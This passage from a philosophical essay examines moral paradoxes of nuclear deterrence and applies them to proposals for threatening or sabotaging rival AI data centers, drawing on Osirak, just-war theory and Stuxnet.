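The obvious alternative is to bluff, which Catholic writers were already debating in the early 1960s. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), an article in the journal *Blackfriars*, cites Anthony Kenny, then a priest, for the point that a volume of essays against the bomb had not quite refuted the case for bluffing. On the invented numbers, a bluff that worked as well as a sincere threat would be clearly better, because a 1 percent chance of an attack with no retaliation means 1 million expected deaths instead of 2 million.

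But in a special deterrent situation, by definition, a bluff would probably fail. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, complained that people who recommend bluffing are changing the subject to a case that was never paradoxical. Kavka added that a defender can bluff while he tries to corrupt himself, and go on bluffing if he fails. When millions of lives are at stake, even a small improvement in the odds may be worth the attempt.

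Bluffing is also hard for a democracy to organize. McMahan pointed out that no politician can campaign on a promise to bluff. Like Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, he thought that the officers who would fire the missiles could not be bluffing. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) replied that these officers intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. This is hard to accept, because an officer who has trained for years to launch missiles at cities knows he has agreed to launch them if ordered, even if he hopes the order will never come.

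Another proposal is to build a machine that retaliates automatically. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that would destroy the earth if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States, and Dworkin considers a milder one that launches American missiles at the attacker's homeland. Such a machine seems to avoid the second paradox, since a defender who is too good to be willing to retaliate may still be able to switch it on in peacetime. Kavka counts these machines as one kind of "retaliation-agent," alongside people known for their vengefulness and the defender's own future, corrupted self.

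Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, objected that if it is wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is also wrong to build a device that will force you to do it, provided there is a real chance those circumstances will arise. Dworkin answered that this assumes what Lackey needed to prove. Kavka already thinks a defender may accept a small risk of doing something terrible, and the machine merely fixes the size of that risk. Dworkin is right about the logic, but the machine also removes the last chance that somebody will refuse to kill 100 million people for nothing. The person who switched it on is still responsible for what it does, as Walzer said of retaliation by computer.

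A leader might hope instead to form a sincere intention now and drop it if an attack came. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that anyone can do this. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she will receive the money tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin. She is then free to change her mind.

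The money is harder to win than it looks, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If she plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink it, and telling herself that she will drink it doesn't help. Hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink it would give her an excellent reason, but the contract rules out such arrangements, and hypnosis too. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

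A president who plans to give up the intention to retaliate as soon as the missiles land is in much the same position, and does not really have the intention. The comparison is imperfect because the woman knows the afternoon will come, while the president expects no attack, and it may be easier to intend something one never expects to do. The president is also free to make outside arrangements, such as staking the country's reputation on retaliating. Lewis noted that the paradox would disappear if such arrangements made it right to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine that protecting a reputation could justify the loss of 100 million lives.

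### Kenny: the intention is wrong

In his later book Kavka reduced the first paradox to three claims that cannot all be true:

- It would be wrong to retaliate.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- The Wrongful Intentions Principle is true.

He complained that the American bishops seemed to accept all three. Most of his critics can be sorted by which one they reject.

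Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, denies that the intention is permissible. He thinks attaching a condition to a wrongful intention doesn't make it better. A judge may intend to imprison someone if a jury convicts him, but only because it is right to imprison people whom juries convict. If an act is wrong in all circumstances, no condition can make intending it right.

Kenny reports an exchange in *The Times* in 1983 over an argument very like Kavka's. Suppose a person has a duty to make sure that the occasion for an immoral act never arises, and can do so only by intending the act. Is the intention still immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise, and that deterrence offers no such certainty. Kenny thought this was decisive. It may be decisive against someone who thinks that successful deterrence makes the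 intention empty, but Kavka accepts that the intention is real and that it brings some risk of mass murder, 1 percent in the invented example. He thinks the risk is worth taking.

Kenny conceded that a government can deter without a firm intention if its leaders keep the option open. But he argued that this makes little moral difference, because if something is absolutely wrong, being willing to do it is absolutely wrong too. He also thought that being a soldier was an honorable profession, and found it horrible that readiness to commit mass murder had become the mark of a good soldier.

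Defenders of deterrence may think peace is worth this. Kenny replied that leaders in a nuclear war would have only minutes to decide, so they would probably do whatever they had been prepared to do in peacetime. That is a good reason to worry about the consequences of intentions, but Kavka's calculation already includes those consequences. Kenny's real objection is to the willingness itself. He wanted to ask every defender of deterrence what he would do if it failed. Kenny thought that someone who would surrender was fundamentally on his side, but that someone who would launch the missiles, and meant it, had "murder in his heart." Kavka could agree and still hold, as his third paradox states, that the situation may call for such a person.

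### Gauthier: retaliation can be rational

A version of this problem concerns rationality instead of morality. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, traces it to strategists of the 1950s, who admitted that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and so irrational, but still saw a use in seriously threatening one. In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a solution. He argued that if forming an intention is the best way for someone to achieve his aims, it is rational to form it and therefore rational to act on it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes Gauthier as challenging a central dogma that it is always rational to maximize one's own expected utility.

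Haggling gives some support to Gauthier's view. In Dworkin's example, a seller would accept anything above $100, and the buyer, who would pay up to $150, offers $110. The seller's best chance of getting $125 may be to commit himself irrevocably to refusing anything less. If the buyer doesn't budge, the seller loses a sale he would have liked to make, but he wasn't foolish to commit himself. Dworkin agrees, and thinks the seller may not be an irrational person even if he then keeps his word. But he thinks the refusal itself is irrational, because by then the seller has no independent reason to turn down $110.

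In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if an earlier commitment guarantees that the defender will retaliate. But then the defender has no choice left to make, and it hardly matters whether the choice would have been rational.

Gauthier later changed his view, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he says that he sometimes departs significantly from his 1984 paper. In a later article, MacIntosh explains that the earlier theory was meant to show that it can be rational both to keep a promise to cooperate and to carry out a threat to retaliate, while the later theory covers only the promise. The two cases differ because someone who keeps his side of a bargain after the other person has kept hers has usually still gained from the bargain, whereas a defender whose threat has failed has gained nothing from it and would make himself worse off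 by carrying it out.

Even the original theory would not have shown that retaliation is right, because a gangster can have excellent reasons, given his aims, to carry out his threats. Lewis pointed out that whether an act is rational and whether it is moral become the same question if the person's aims are good and urgent enough, and a country's aim of surviving may qualify. But the country would still have to explain how killing 100 million people after deterrence has failed serves any good aim.

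### Lewis: right to form, wrong to fulfill

Lewis agreed with Kavka and gave up the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He questioned Gauthier's claim that someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction.

Lewis found it harder to judge the people involved. If nuclear deterrence really is a special deterrent situation, a missile officer who has formed the intention to retaliate has done the best thing possible to protect his country, but he is also ready to massacre people who never chose to attack it. Lewis thought such an officer is a mixture of good and evil, and that only a Last Judge, in whom Lewis did not believe, would need a single verdict on him. This seems a sensible way to think about other people,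 but it is less help to a young officer who is wondering whether to become such a person.

Lewis also thought the whole puzzle was "completely bogus" as a description of American deterrence. After a nuclear attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how many of his own people could still be saved, what weapons the enemy had left, or even which way the wind was blowing. A counterattack might accomplish nothing, but it might also destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired, or stop the war, so he could never know that it would achieve only revenge. He could intend to strike back only if it would be right, and only as hard as would be right. Lewis was sure that this would be enough to deter any enemy.

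The invented example assumed that retaliation would save nobody, but Lewis is right that no president could be certain of this. Suppose a strike on the rival's remaining missiles would kill 20 million people but had an even chance of saving 60 million. On average it would save 30 million people, more than it killed, so it might be justified, at least for someone willing to count lives in this way.

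Kavka and Kenny suspected that a threat of all-out revenge must still be in the background, since fear of it would keep a limited nuclear war limited. Lewis answered that the government need not intend such revenge. American war plans did contain "massive attack options," but a government can have a plan without intending to follow it, and the plan will frighten the enemy anyway. This may clear the president of intending mass murder, but the deterrent would still depend partly on a hostage population, as Ramsey's did.

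### McMahan: the wrong lies in the risk

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but not because of the intention it requires. He called the objection based on that intention the Deontologist's Argument, after deontology, the view that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences.

His first objection is a dilemma about whether the ban on the intention is absolute. If it isn't, good enough consequences can outweigh it, and defenders of deterrence will say that they do. If it is absolute, a government that successfully deters war for fifty years does something just as wrong as a government that burns cities. Hardly anyone believes this. The American bishops conditionally accepted deterrence, but they would never have accepted the destruction of cities, even conditionally. Dworkin replied that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally wrong. Shooting at a baby with five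 bullets in a six-shooter is not as bad as shooting with six, but nobody may do either. That seems a fair answer, and it leaves the ban on the intention in place.

McMahan's better argument is about two imaginary countries that face the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if they are attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read some moral philosophy and have carefully avoided deciding whether they would retaliate. The enemy senses their hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. McMahan gives no numbers, but suppose that Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 5 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. Under the Deontologist's Argument, only Sinceria is in the wrong, even though it has a 1 percent chance of committing mass murder and Incertia has a 2.5 percent chance.

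This is a strong reason to think the intention is not what matters most. McMahan proposed instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong for citizens to support a policy that risks mass murder in their name. He did not treat these principles as absolute, so the size of the risk matters, as does what would happen without the threat.

With the invented numbers, the threat cuts a country's risk of suffering mass murder from 10 percent to 1 percent and raises its risk of committing mass murder from zero to 1 percent. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will make the threat. McMahan thinks there is a special duty not to commit mass murder oneself, on top of the general duty to prevent it, but he admits that much worse consequences could override the special duty, which makes his view much closer to Kavka's than to Kenny's.

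McMahan also gave little weight to the worry that running the deterrent corrupts people. He thought it hardly plausible to object to nuclear weapons because they were bad for President Reagan or Mrs. Thatcher, when the people who mainly need protecting are those who would die. If he is right, Kavka's third paradox is less troubling than it sounds, since a leader's loss of virtue matters far less than 8 million lives.

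### Dworkin: explaining the threat to those it endangers

Dworkin thought that intentions do matter, and he compared two imaginary missile shields to explain why. Each can turn back half of an enemy's missiles. The first, which Kavka had invented and called an autoretaliator, sends them to the enemy's cities. The second sends them back to where they were launched, which for many is near a town. The two shields might endanger the same number of civilians.

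The difference appears if the enemy moves its civilians out of the way. A government that relies on the autoretaliator, or on ordinary nuclear threats, has to find the civilians again and aim at their new homes, because otherwise its threat no longer deters. A government with the bounce-back shield doesn't have to do anything, because its plan never depended on the civilians being in danger, even though the government foresaw that they would be. This test is much like asking whether a threat would still work if no civilian could be hurt, but it depends on what a government would do, which is often easier to find out than what it intends.

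Dworkin admitted that his view would allow a shield that bounced missiles onto Switzerland, whose people are no more to blame than the aggressor's civilians. He also asked, without answering, whether a country may turn a missile aimed at a town of 80,000 back on the city of 8 million it came from. A rule of proportionality would presumably forbid this, so a defense can pass his test and still be wrong.

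Kenny starts from the wrongness of bombing civilians and concludes that the threat is wrong. Dworkin reverses this usual order and starts with the threat. Like Gauthier, he thinks that a government entitled to make a threat doesn't need separate permission to carry it out. He asks whether the government can justify the threat to the people it puts at risk.

A threat is easy to justify when it is made against an aggressor, who has no right to attack and can avoid all harm by staying at home. Dworkin gives the example of fining drunk drivers to pay for the care of accident victims, including victims they did not injure. The drivers have no good complaint, since the law warned them and they could have stayed sober. But a child in Moscow could not avoid the threatened harm, because she had no control over what the Soviet government did.

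Dworkin rejected the defense that deterrence was good for Soviet civilians too because fear of nuclear war prevented a conventional war that would have killed more of them. He didn't think anybody had evidence for this. Even if it were true, he thought people may be put at risk for their own good only by those they have some control over, and Soviet citizens had no control over the American government. He also thought it is worse to be a target than to be in danger. Pedestrians accept that cars will kill some of them, but they would not accept a lottery that deliberately killed the same number of people for the same benefits.

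The invented numbers make his point clearer. On average, the threat saves 9 million lives on the defender's side and causes 1 million deaths on the other, for a net saving of 8 million. The civilians on the other side who would die gain nothing from the threat. But the 9 million are innocent too, and they would have to die so that their government could avoid threatening anyone. Dworkin would tell them that morality limits what a government may do even for very good ends. Many people would agree with him if the threat saved 9 lives and caused 1 death, but it is harder to be sure when the numbers are in the millions.

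## If no civilian would be hurt, is a threat against an AI project free of the paradox?

Kavka's paradoxes begin with a threat to kill innocent people. Suppose instead that a government has built a data center in a desert, a hundred miles from the nearest town. It has its own power plant and serves no hospitals, banks or customers. It is used only to train a single AI system that a rival government has good reason to fear, and it is empty for several hours each night. The rival announces that if training goes past a certain point, it will destroy the building while nobody is there.

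Few real facilities could be attacked without hurting civilians, but such a case is conceivable. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want data centers kept away from cities, describe an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence as a desert compound that a rival could easily watch by satellite and attack.

### Kavka's conditions

Kavka's first condition for a special deterrent situation is that the defender probably has to intend harm to innocent people. A threat against an AI project doesn't meet this condition, because the rival intends to wreck chips and cooling equipment. The threat also passes the test that Ramsey's proposal failed, since it doesn't rely on harm to civilians.

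Kavka also required that both the offense and the threatened response do very great harm. A superintelligence controlled by the wrong people, or by no one, might do enormous harm, but the strike would cost its victims only some billions of dollars in hardware.

His requirement that the threat would very likely work is also doubtful, and this time the doubt counts against the rival. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a scenario in which China fears American superintelligence and is already sabotaging American projects. He estimates about a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, and about a 25 percent chance that the whole chain of events happens and slows AI development by at least six months.

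The remaining condition is that the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. In the nuclear case, the reason was that doing so would kill millions of people. A strike in the desert would kill nobody, so any conclusive reason against it must be something else.

The paradoxes therefore no longer apply. If bombing the empty building would be permissible, the Wrongful Intentions Principle doesn't rule out intending to do it, and a good leader can form that intention without first making himself vengeful. If bombing it would be wrong, then under the same principle the threat is wrong too. Someone could revive Kavka's argument by saying that an unjust strike is still worth threatening if the threat prevents a catastrophe, but that puzzle would be much milder because the strike would destroy another country's property rather than kill its people.

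A leader might be entitled to destroy one dangerous AI site and still be wrong to announce a standing policy of destroying such sites. Kavka pointed out that intentions have "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not the intention is carried out. These effects helped the moral case for nuclear threats, but they can also count against a threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he and two RAND colleagues gave earlier, that if each government watches the other's laboratories for a danger that is very hard to recognize, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

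### A threat that is still worth carrying out

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize a second difference between the desert case and the nuclear one. The desert strike would come before the harm, while retaliation in the invented nuclear example came after it and saved nobody.

Suppose the desert project, if completed, has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 million deaths, or 10 million expected deaths. Suppose also that destroying the building would only halve the danger, because the owner can rebuild or train the system elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If the rival makes its threat and the owner ignores it, a strike would still save 5 million lives on average, provided it did not start a war. The rival's reason for making the threat is therefore also a reason to carry it out.

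This removes the difficulty that the toxin puzzle illustrated. A president who threatened nuclear retaliation had to intend something he would have no good reason to do when the time came. The rival's leader is more like a woman who can win a million dollars by intending to take a medicine she needs anyway. She can easily form that intention, and others will have little trouble believing her.

But if a threat is worth carrying out, somebody may well carry it out. Defenders of nuclear deterrence could say that they expected never to use the weapons, which is harder for defenders of MAIM to say. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if governments fail to agree on what is unacceptable, "early escalations themselves act as a message" that one of them has crossed a line. Some sabotage is therefore part of how the system works. If Delaney is right that the United States would refuse to back down about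 40 percent of the time, China would often have to choose between going further and giving up.

The rival would also be striking first. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see, while the owner of the desert data center has attacked nobody. Mazarr thinks nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike the policy. Kavka's leader had to explain why he would kill innocent people when it could no longer do any good. That question is easier for the leader who bombs the data center, but he also has to explain what entitles him to attack at all.

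The obvious justification is self-defense. Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, derives the right of self-defense from a principle about who should bear an unavoidable harm. If a person's wrongful conduct forces someone else to choose between harming him and being harmed, she may harm him, provided the two harms are roughly proportional. The desert case fits this principle well, but only if training the system is wrongful.

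Giving a warning doesn't settle whether carrying out the threat is right. Farrell says it is far from obvious how warning someone that you will harm her makes it right to do so when she ignores you. A mugger's warning, for example, doesn't justify hurting a victim who keeps her wallet.

### How early may a state strike?

In an Oxford lecture defending in principle an early Israeli strike on Iran, Meisels (2011) describes a range of views on when a state may strike first, from pre-empting an imminent attack to preventing a distant danger. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, took a strict view, writing in 1842 that the need for defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation." European writers at the other end of the range, from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, would allow a war merely to stop a neighbor from becoming too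 strong.

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, looked for a position between these. He thought Webster's rule permitted little more than a reflex, but he rejected any attack that was "merely preventive." A state may strike first, he argued, when it faces a sufficient threat, which has three parts:

- The other side has shown a clear intent to injure.
- It is actively preparing, to a degree that makes the intent a real danger.
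- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed its army in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president had announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thought Egypt probably did not plan to start the war. He still considered the Israeli strike legitimate, partly because Egypt could keep its regular army at the border indefinitely, while Israel had to call up reservists and could not keep them mobilized for long.

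An AI project comes closest to meeting the third part. If AI systems can take over AI research and race ahead within months, a rival that waits may lose its last chance to act. The second part is harder to judge because the same chips and training methods can serve peaceful or hostile ends. The first part, an intent to injure, is usually missing. A company that trains a powerful model may not want to hurt anyone, and a government that loses control of one may injure people without intending to.

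Hendrycks and Khoja sometimes argue more like the older writers. They describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to keep "some balance of power," and they say that a rival that dismisses demands for transparency would confirm its belligerent intentions. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, had looked for much the same signs: growing power, a record of ambition, and a refusal to give guarantees. Walzer replaced each sign with a stricter one because he thought Vattel's would permit far too many wars.

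Meisels considers two objections to striking early. First, if states may attack to prevent distant dangers, they will do so often, relying on biased guesses, and any state that expects such an attack will have a reason to strike even earlier. Second, a country that has committed no aggression still has a right not to be attacked. She thinks both objections can be overcome. On the first, a general permission might be disastrous even though a particular strike would be right. On the second, she reports that McMahan and the philosopher David Luban draw a comparison with the crime of conspiracy, in which people plotting a murder can lose their immunity before anyone fires a shot, though McMahan adds that the burden of proof is very high.

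Meisels also cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's example of a terrorist who is about to plant a nuclear bomb that will explode in a year. Nobody will be able to find the bomb once it is planted. Hardly anyone would insist on waiting eleven months to stop him just because the explosion is not imminent. Supporters of MAIM can say that an intelligence recursion is similar, since the last moment to stop it may come long before the harm. The timing is comparable, but unlike Fletcher's terrorist, who has threatened to plant a bomb, a laboratory has only announced that it is training a model.

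Luban would count an attack as imminent if it is all but certain, however far off. He later added that when the stakes are higher, a lower probability will do. That rule is sensible for ordinary dangers but hard to control when someone fears the end of the world. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a frightened government could accuse almost any large laboratory of posing that much risk. Luban limits his doctrine to rogue states with a violent ideology and a violent record, and Meisels insists that the attack must still be very likely. These limits help, but Washington and Beijing would each have to apply them to the other.

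### The bombing of Osirak

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq is the nearest real case to the desert data center. On June 7, fourteen Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (Ruys, 2018) reports that the attack took two minutes. Israel told the United Nations that the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target.

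The Israelis attacked before the uranium fuel was in the reactor, and on a Sunday, in the hope that the foreign experts would be away. They argued that bombing a working reactor would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, though Ruys notes that experts disagreed about this. The raid still killed four people, one of them a French technician. Meisels quotes a defense of the raid as legitimate prevention, on the ground that it involved no attack on innocent people, intended or unintended, but the deaths mean that this is not quite true. A government that tries to bomb an empty building can't always be sure that no one is inside.

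Other governments objected to Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor mainly for reasons other than the four deaths. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the General Assembly did so by 109 votes to 2. The International Atomic Energy Agency said its inspectors had found no sign of Iraq diverting nuclear material, and France denied that the reactor was for weapons. Several governments, including Britain's, denied that Israel had any urgent need to defend itself. Sweden warned that Israel's reasoning could extend self-defense "almost limitlessly" to every future danger a state chose to imagine. The United States complained mainly that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

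Time's *Attack* gave estimates of how long Iraq would need to build a nuclear bomb, ranging from one year, according to Israeli intelligence, to ten, according to nuclear regulators. Ruys argues that even if Israel was right about Iraq's plans, building a weapon does not mean a state is about to use it. Most states want nuclear weapons to deter enemies and gain influence, and they know that using one would probably provoke massive retaliation.

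Israel's case was mixed on Walzer's criteria. Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and denied its right to exist, which is better evidence of hostile intent than most AI projects provide. But Israel quoted Saddam Hussein out of context to strengthen the point. Its best argument was that waiting would make any later attack much bloodier.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, Osiraq and Anticipatory Self-Defense* argues that later events vindicated Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, because the American-led forces that fought Iraq in 1991 did not face a nuclear-armed enemy. That may be a good reason to be glad of the raid, but it is a weaker reason to think Israel was justified, since nobody in 1981 could have known that this war would happen. The argument also assumes that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by 1991.

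As with Iraq's Osirak reactor, a strike on a data center harms the fewest people if it comes early, before the reactor has fuel or the data center has staff, but that is also when there is the least evidence of what the site is for. The AI case is harder in one respect. Iraq had promised in a treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors were checking, whereas with AI there is usually no such promise and no inspector who could contradict a mistaken accusation.

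### Who is threatening whom?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that "coercive" better describes the bid for dominance, and that resisting a bid so close to an act of war is self-defense.

Threatening to destroy a building is coercive even when it is justified, just as threatening to shoot a burglar is. The disagreement is about whether the builder has already done something wrong.

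If the fear is that a rival will dominate others, it is hard to show in advance that it would. A state may gain overwhelming power and not use it to attack anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964 but has never used one in war. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that superintelligence could cancel everyone else's deterrent, which China's first bomb could not. That difference matters if their forecast is right, but a forecast of what a rival could do doesn't establish what it intends.

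They have a better argument if the fear is that the builder will lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if anyone starts a full-speed intelligence recursion with today's safeguards, loss of control is "highly likely and the default." They contrast this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton thought a risk of igniting the atmosphere above about three in a million would be too high. A government that knowingly runs a risk of 10 percent or more of killing everyone is wronging people in every country, including its own, however peaceful its aims. Because extreme recklessness is also wrongful, Farrell's principle fits this danger better than Walzer's requirement of hostile intent, which was not made for it.

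A government can make this argument only if it isn't doing the same thing. A state that bombed a rival's recursion for endangering the world and then continued its own would be removing a competitor. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, and that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own work. Dworkin wanted governments to be able to justify their threats to the people they endanger. Such a justification seems to require at least that the government accept the same limit.

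Such a threat also raises the question of fair notice. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people see training AI as a normal, legitimate activity and launching missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but a government can't create a duty for its neighbors just by announcing a red line. Walzer held that ordinary arms-race preparations do not count as a threat unless they break a limit that the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. If two governments agreed to ban intelligence recursion and allow inspections, and one of them cheated, the other would have a much stronger case for a strike than it has today.

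### How much would the rival need to know?

The rival needs to be right about several things at once. Suppose its intelligence officers are 80 percent sure of each of four judgments: a dangerous system is being trained in the building, the system is nearly finished, finishing it would be disastrous, and a strike would prevent this. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. A leader could feel confident about each judgment even though at least one of them is probably wrong.

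Even 80 percent may be hard to reach. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show what the chips are computing. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival may not be able to judge how dangerous a system is even when the project isn't hidden. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on reliable observation and that its supporters underestimate how hard this is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives a checklist for successful deterrence, which includes a red line that others can monitor and that the other side must cross to do the unwanted thing. A ban on recursion may fail both tests if a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually.

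Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. The law uses words like "reasonable," and some vagueness can make a threat more effective because nobody wants to find out exactly where the line is. The second reply is a good answer to the charge that vague threats can't deter, but a weaker answer to the moral objection, because in court someone other than the accuser decides what was reasonable.

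How sure the rival must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it destroyed an empty building by mistake, it could apologize and pay for a new one. That is a good reason to require less proof than for an attack that would kill people, since deaths can't be undone. But Mazarr assumes that strikes on a great power's AI facilities would start a war, and he doubts that intelligence could ever be good enough to justify that. If he is right, destroying even an empty building by mistake would do far more harm than an apology and a new building could repair.

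Mazarr also disputes the need for haste. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, waiting does not greatly increase the risk, and the part of Walzer's test that AI projects met best is in doubt too. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes discouraging conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Walzer holds that a state should try measures like these first if they would work nearly as well as a strike. They would be much less effective against an AI that its own makers could not control.

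### Engineers and guards

The argument so far has assumed that the building is empty. If the rival has to strike during working hours, it will kill engineers, technicians and guards, and it matters whether they count as the innocent people in Kavka's first condition.

Walzer separates combatants from everyone else by whether they are "engaged in harming us." A cook or an electrician at a data center is not. An engineer who trains the system is more like a worker in a munitions factory, whom many just-war writers think an enemy may attack at work but not at home. The comparison has limits, because a munitions worker can easily see what a shell is for, while an engineer may sincerely believe that she is working on a cure for cancer.

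People disagree about who is a legitimate target even when those attacked belong to an armed group. When Israel detonated pagers carried by thousands of Hezbollah operatives in Lebanon, Walzer called the attack "an act of terrorism" for failing to respect the line between combatants and civilians. Yakobson and Gat (2024), in *Israel's Pager Attack and Just War Theory*, replied that it was aimed at combatants, with unusual precision. Even on their view, an AI engineer at home with her family would be hard to count as a legitimate target, because she belongs to no fighting force.

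McMahan and other revisionists base a person's liability less on membership of an army than on responsibility for an unjust threat. By that standard, a chief scientist who knowingly risks everyone's lives might be more liable than a conscript guarding the gate. This is plausible in an extreme case, but a missile could kill an intern as easily as the chief scientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most revisionists would keep the existing law of war mostly unchanged for pragmatic reasons.

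Company guards are civilians whose job is much like a bank guard's. If the guards are soldiers, killing them may still be wrong. Walzer objects to preventive war partly because it kills soldiers who were doing nothing threatening at the time. A sentry outside a data center in peacetime has attacked nobody, so killing him in an unjust strike is a serious wrong even though he is a soldier.

The rival can avoid most of this by attacking at night or giving a warning, as long as it aims only to destroy machines. But experienced researchers are much harder to replace than machines. Delaney's list of steps that China might take includes "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers," which he places between sabotaging data centers and firing missiles at them. A government that chose to kill researchers would want them to be in the building when it attacked.

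## Is cyber sabotage a less harmful way to stop a weapons program?

Bombing even an empty building can start a war, so a government that fears a rival's project may prefer to sabotage it through its computers. The best-known attempt is Stuxnet, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. Iran said the plant was peaceful, but its enemies thought it was a step toward a bomb. As far as anyone knows, Stuxnet broke a lot of machinery without injuring anyone.

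### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes whose rotors turn about 63,000 times a minute. Iran's standard model was an old design that broke often. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) describes two versions of the worm. The earlier one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while feeding the control room a 21-second recording of normal readings. The later one, from 2009, ran the rotors about a third too fast for fifteen minutes, and a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. A rotor shakes at certain speeds and may crack each time it passes through them.

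Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to, because the Iranians would quickly have found the cause. Wearing out the rotors early made the plant look badly run. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) quotes a participant who said the failures were supposed to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid." Iran fired some of its nuclear scientists.

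Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to making Stuxnet. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012, relying largely on unnamed officials, that they built it together in an operation called Olympic Games. As *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells the story, President George W. Bush saw two bad options: support an Israeli air strike, or keep negotiating with Iran and risk failing to reassure Israel. He asked for a third, and the military suggested a cyber operation. Some details may flatter the officials who supplied them, but few specialists doubt that the two countries were responsible.

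### How much did it delay Iran?

The usual estimate of the damage from Stuxnet, 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant. Albright et al. concluded that about 1,000 machines had broken, out of a peak of 8,692, and that Stuxnet was a plausible cause. Poor parts or careless assembly could also have caused the failures. Officials close to the agency said that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges might fail in a normal year, which would be about 870 at a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 in a few months is unusual, but nobody knows exactly how many Stuxnet broke.

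Estimates of the delay differ even more:

- Langner put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at two years.
- Albright's institute concluded in 2011, in a report that Iran Times quotes, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could enrich further for a bomb.
- Jones (2011), in *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?*, found that production had stayed steady.
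- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and thought the worm might even have been a net benefit to Tehran.

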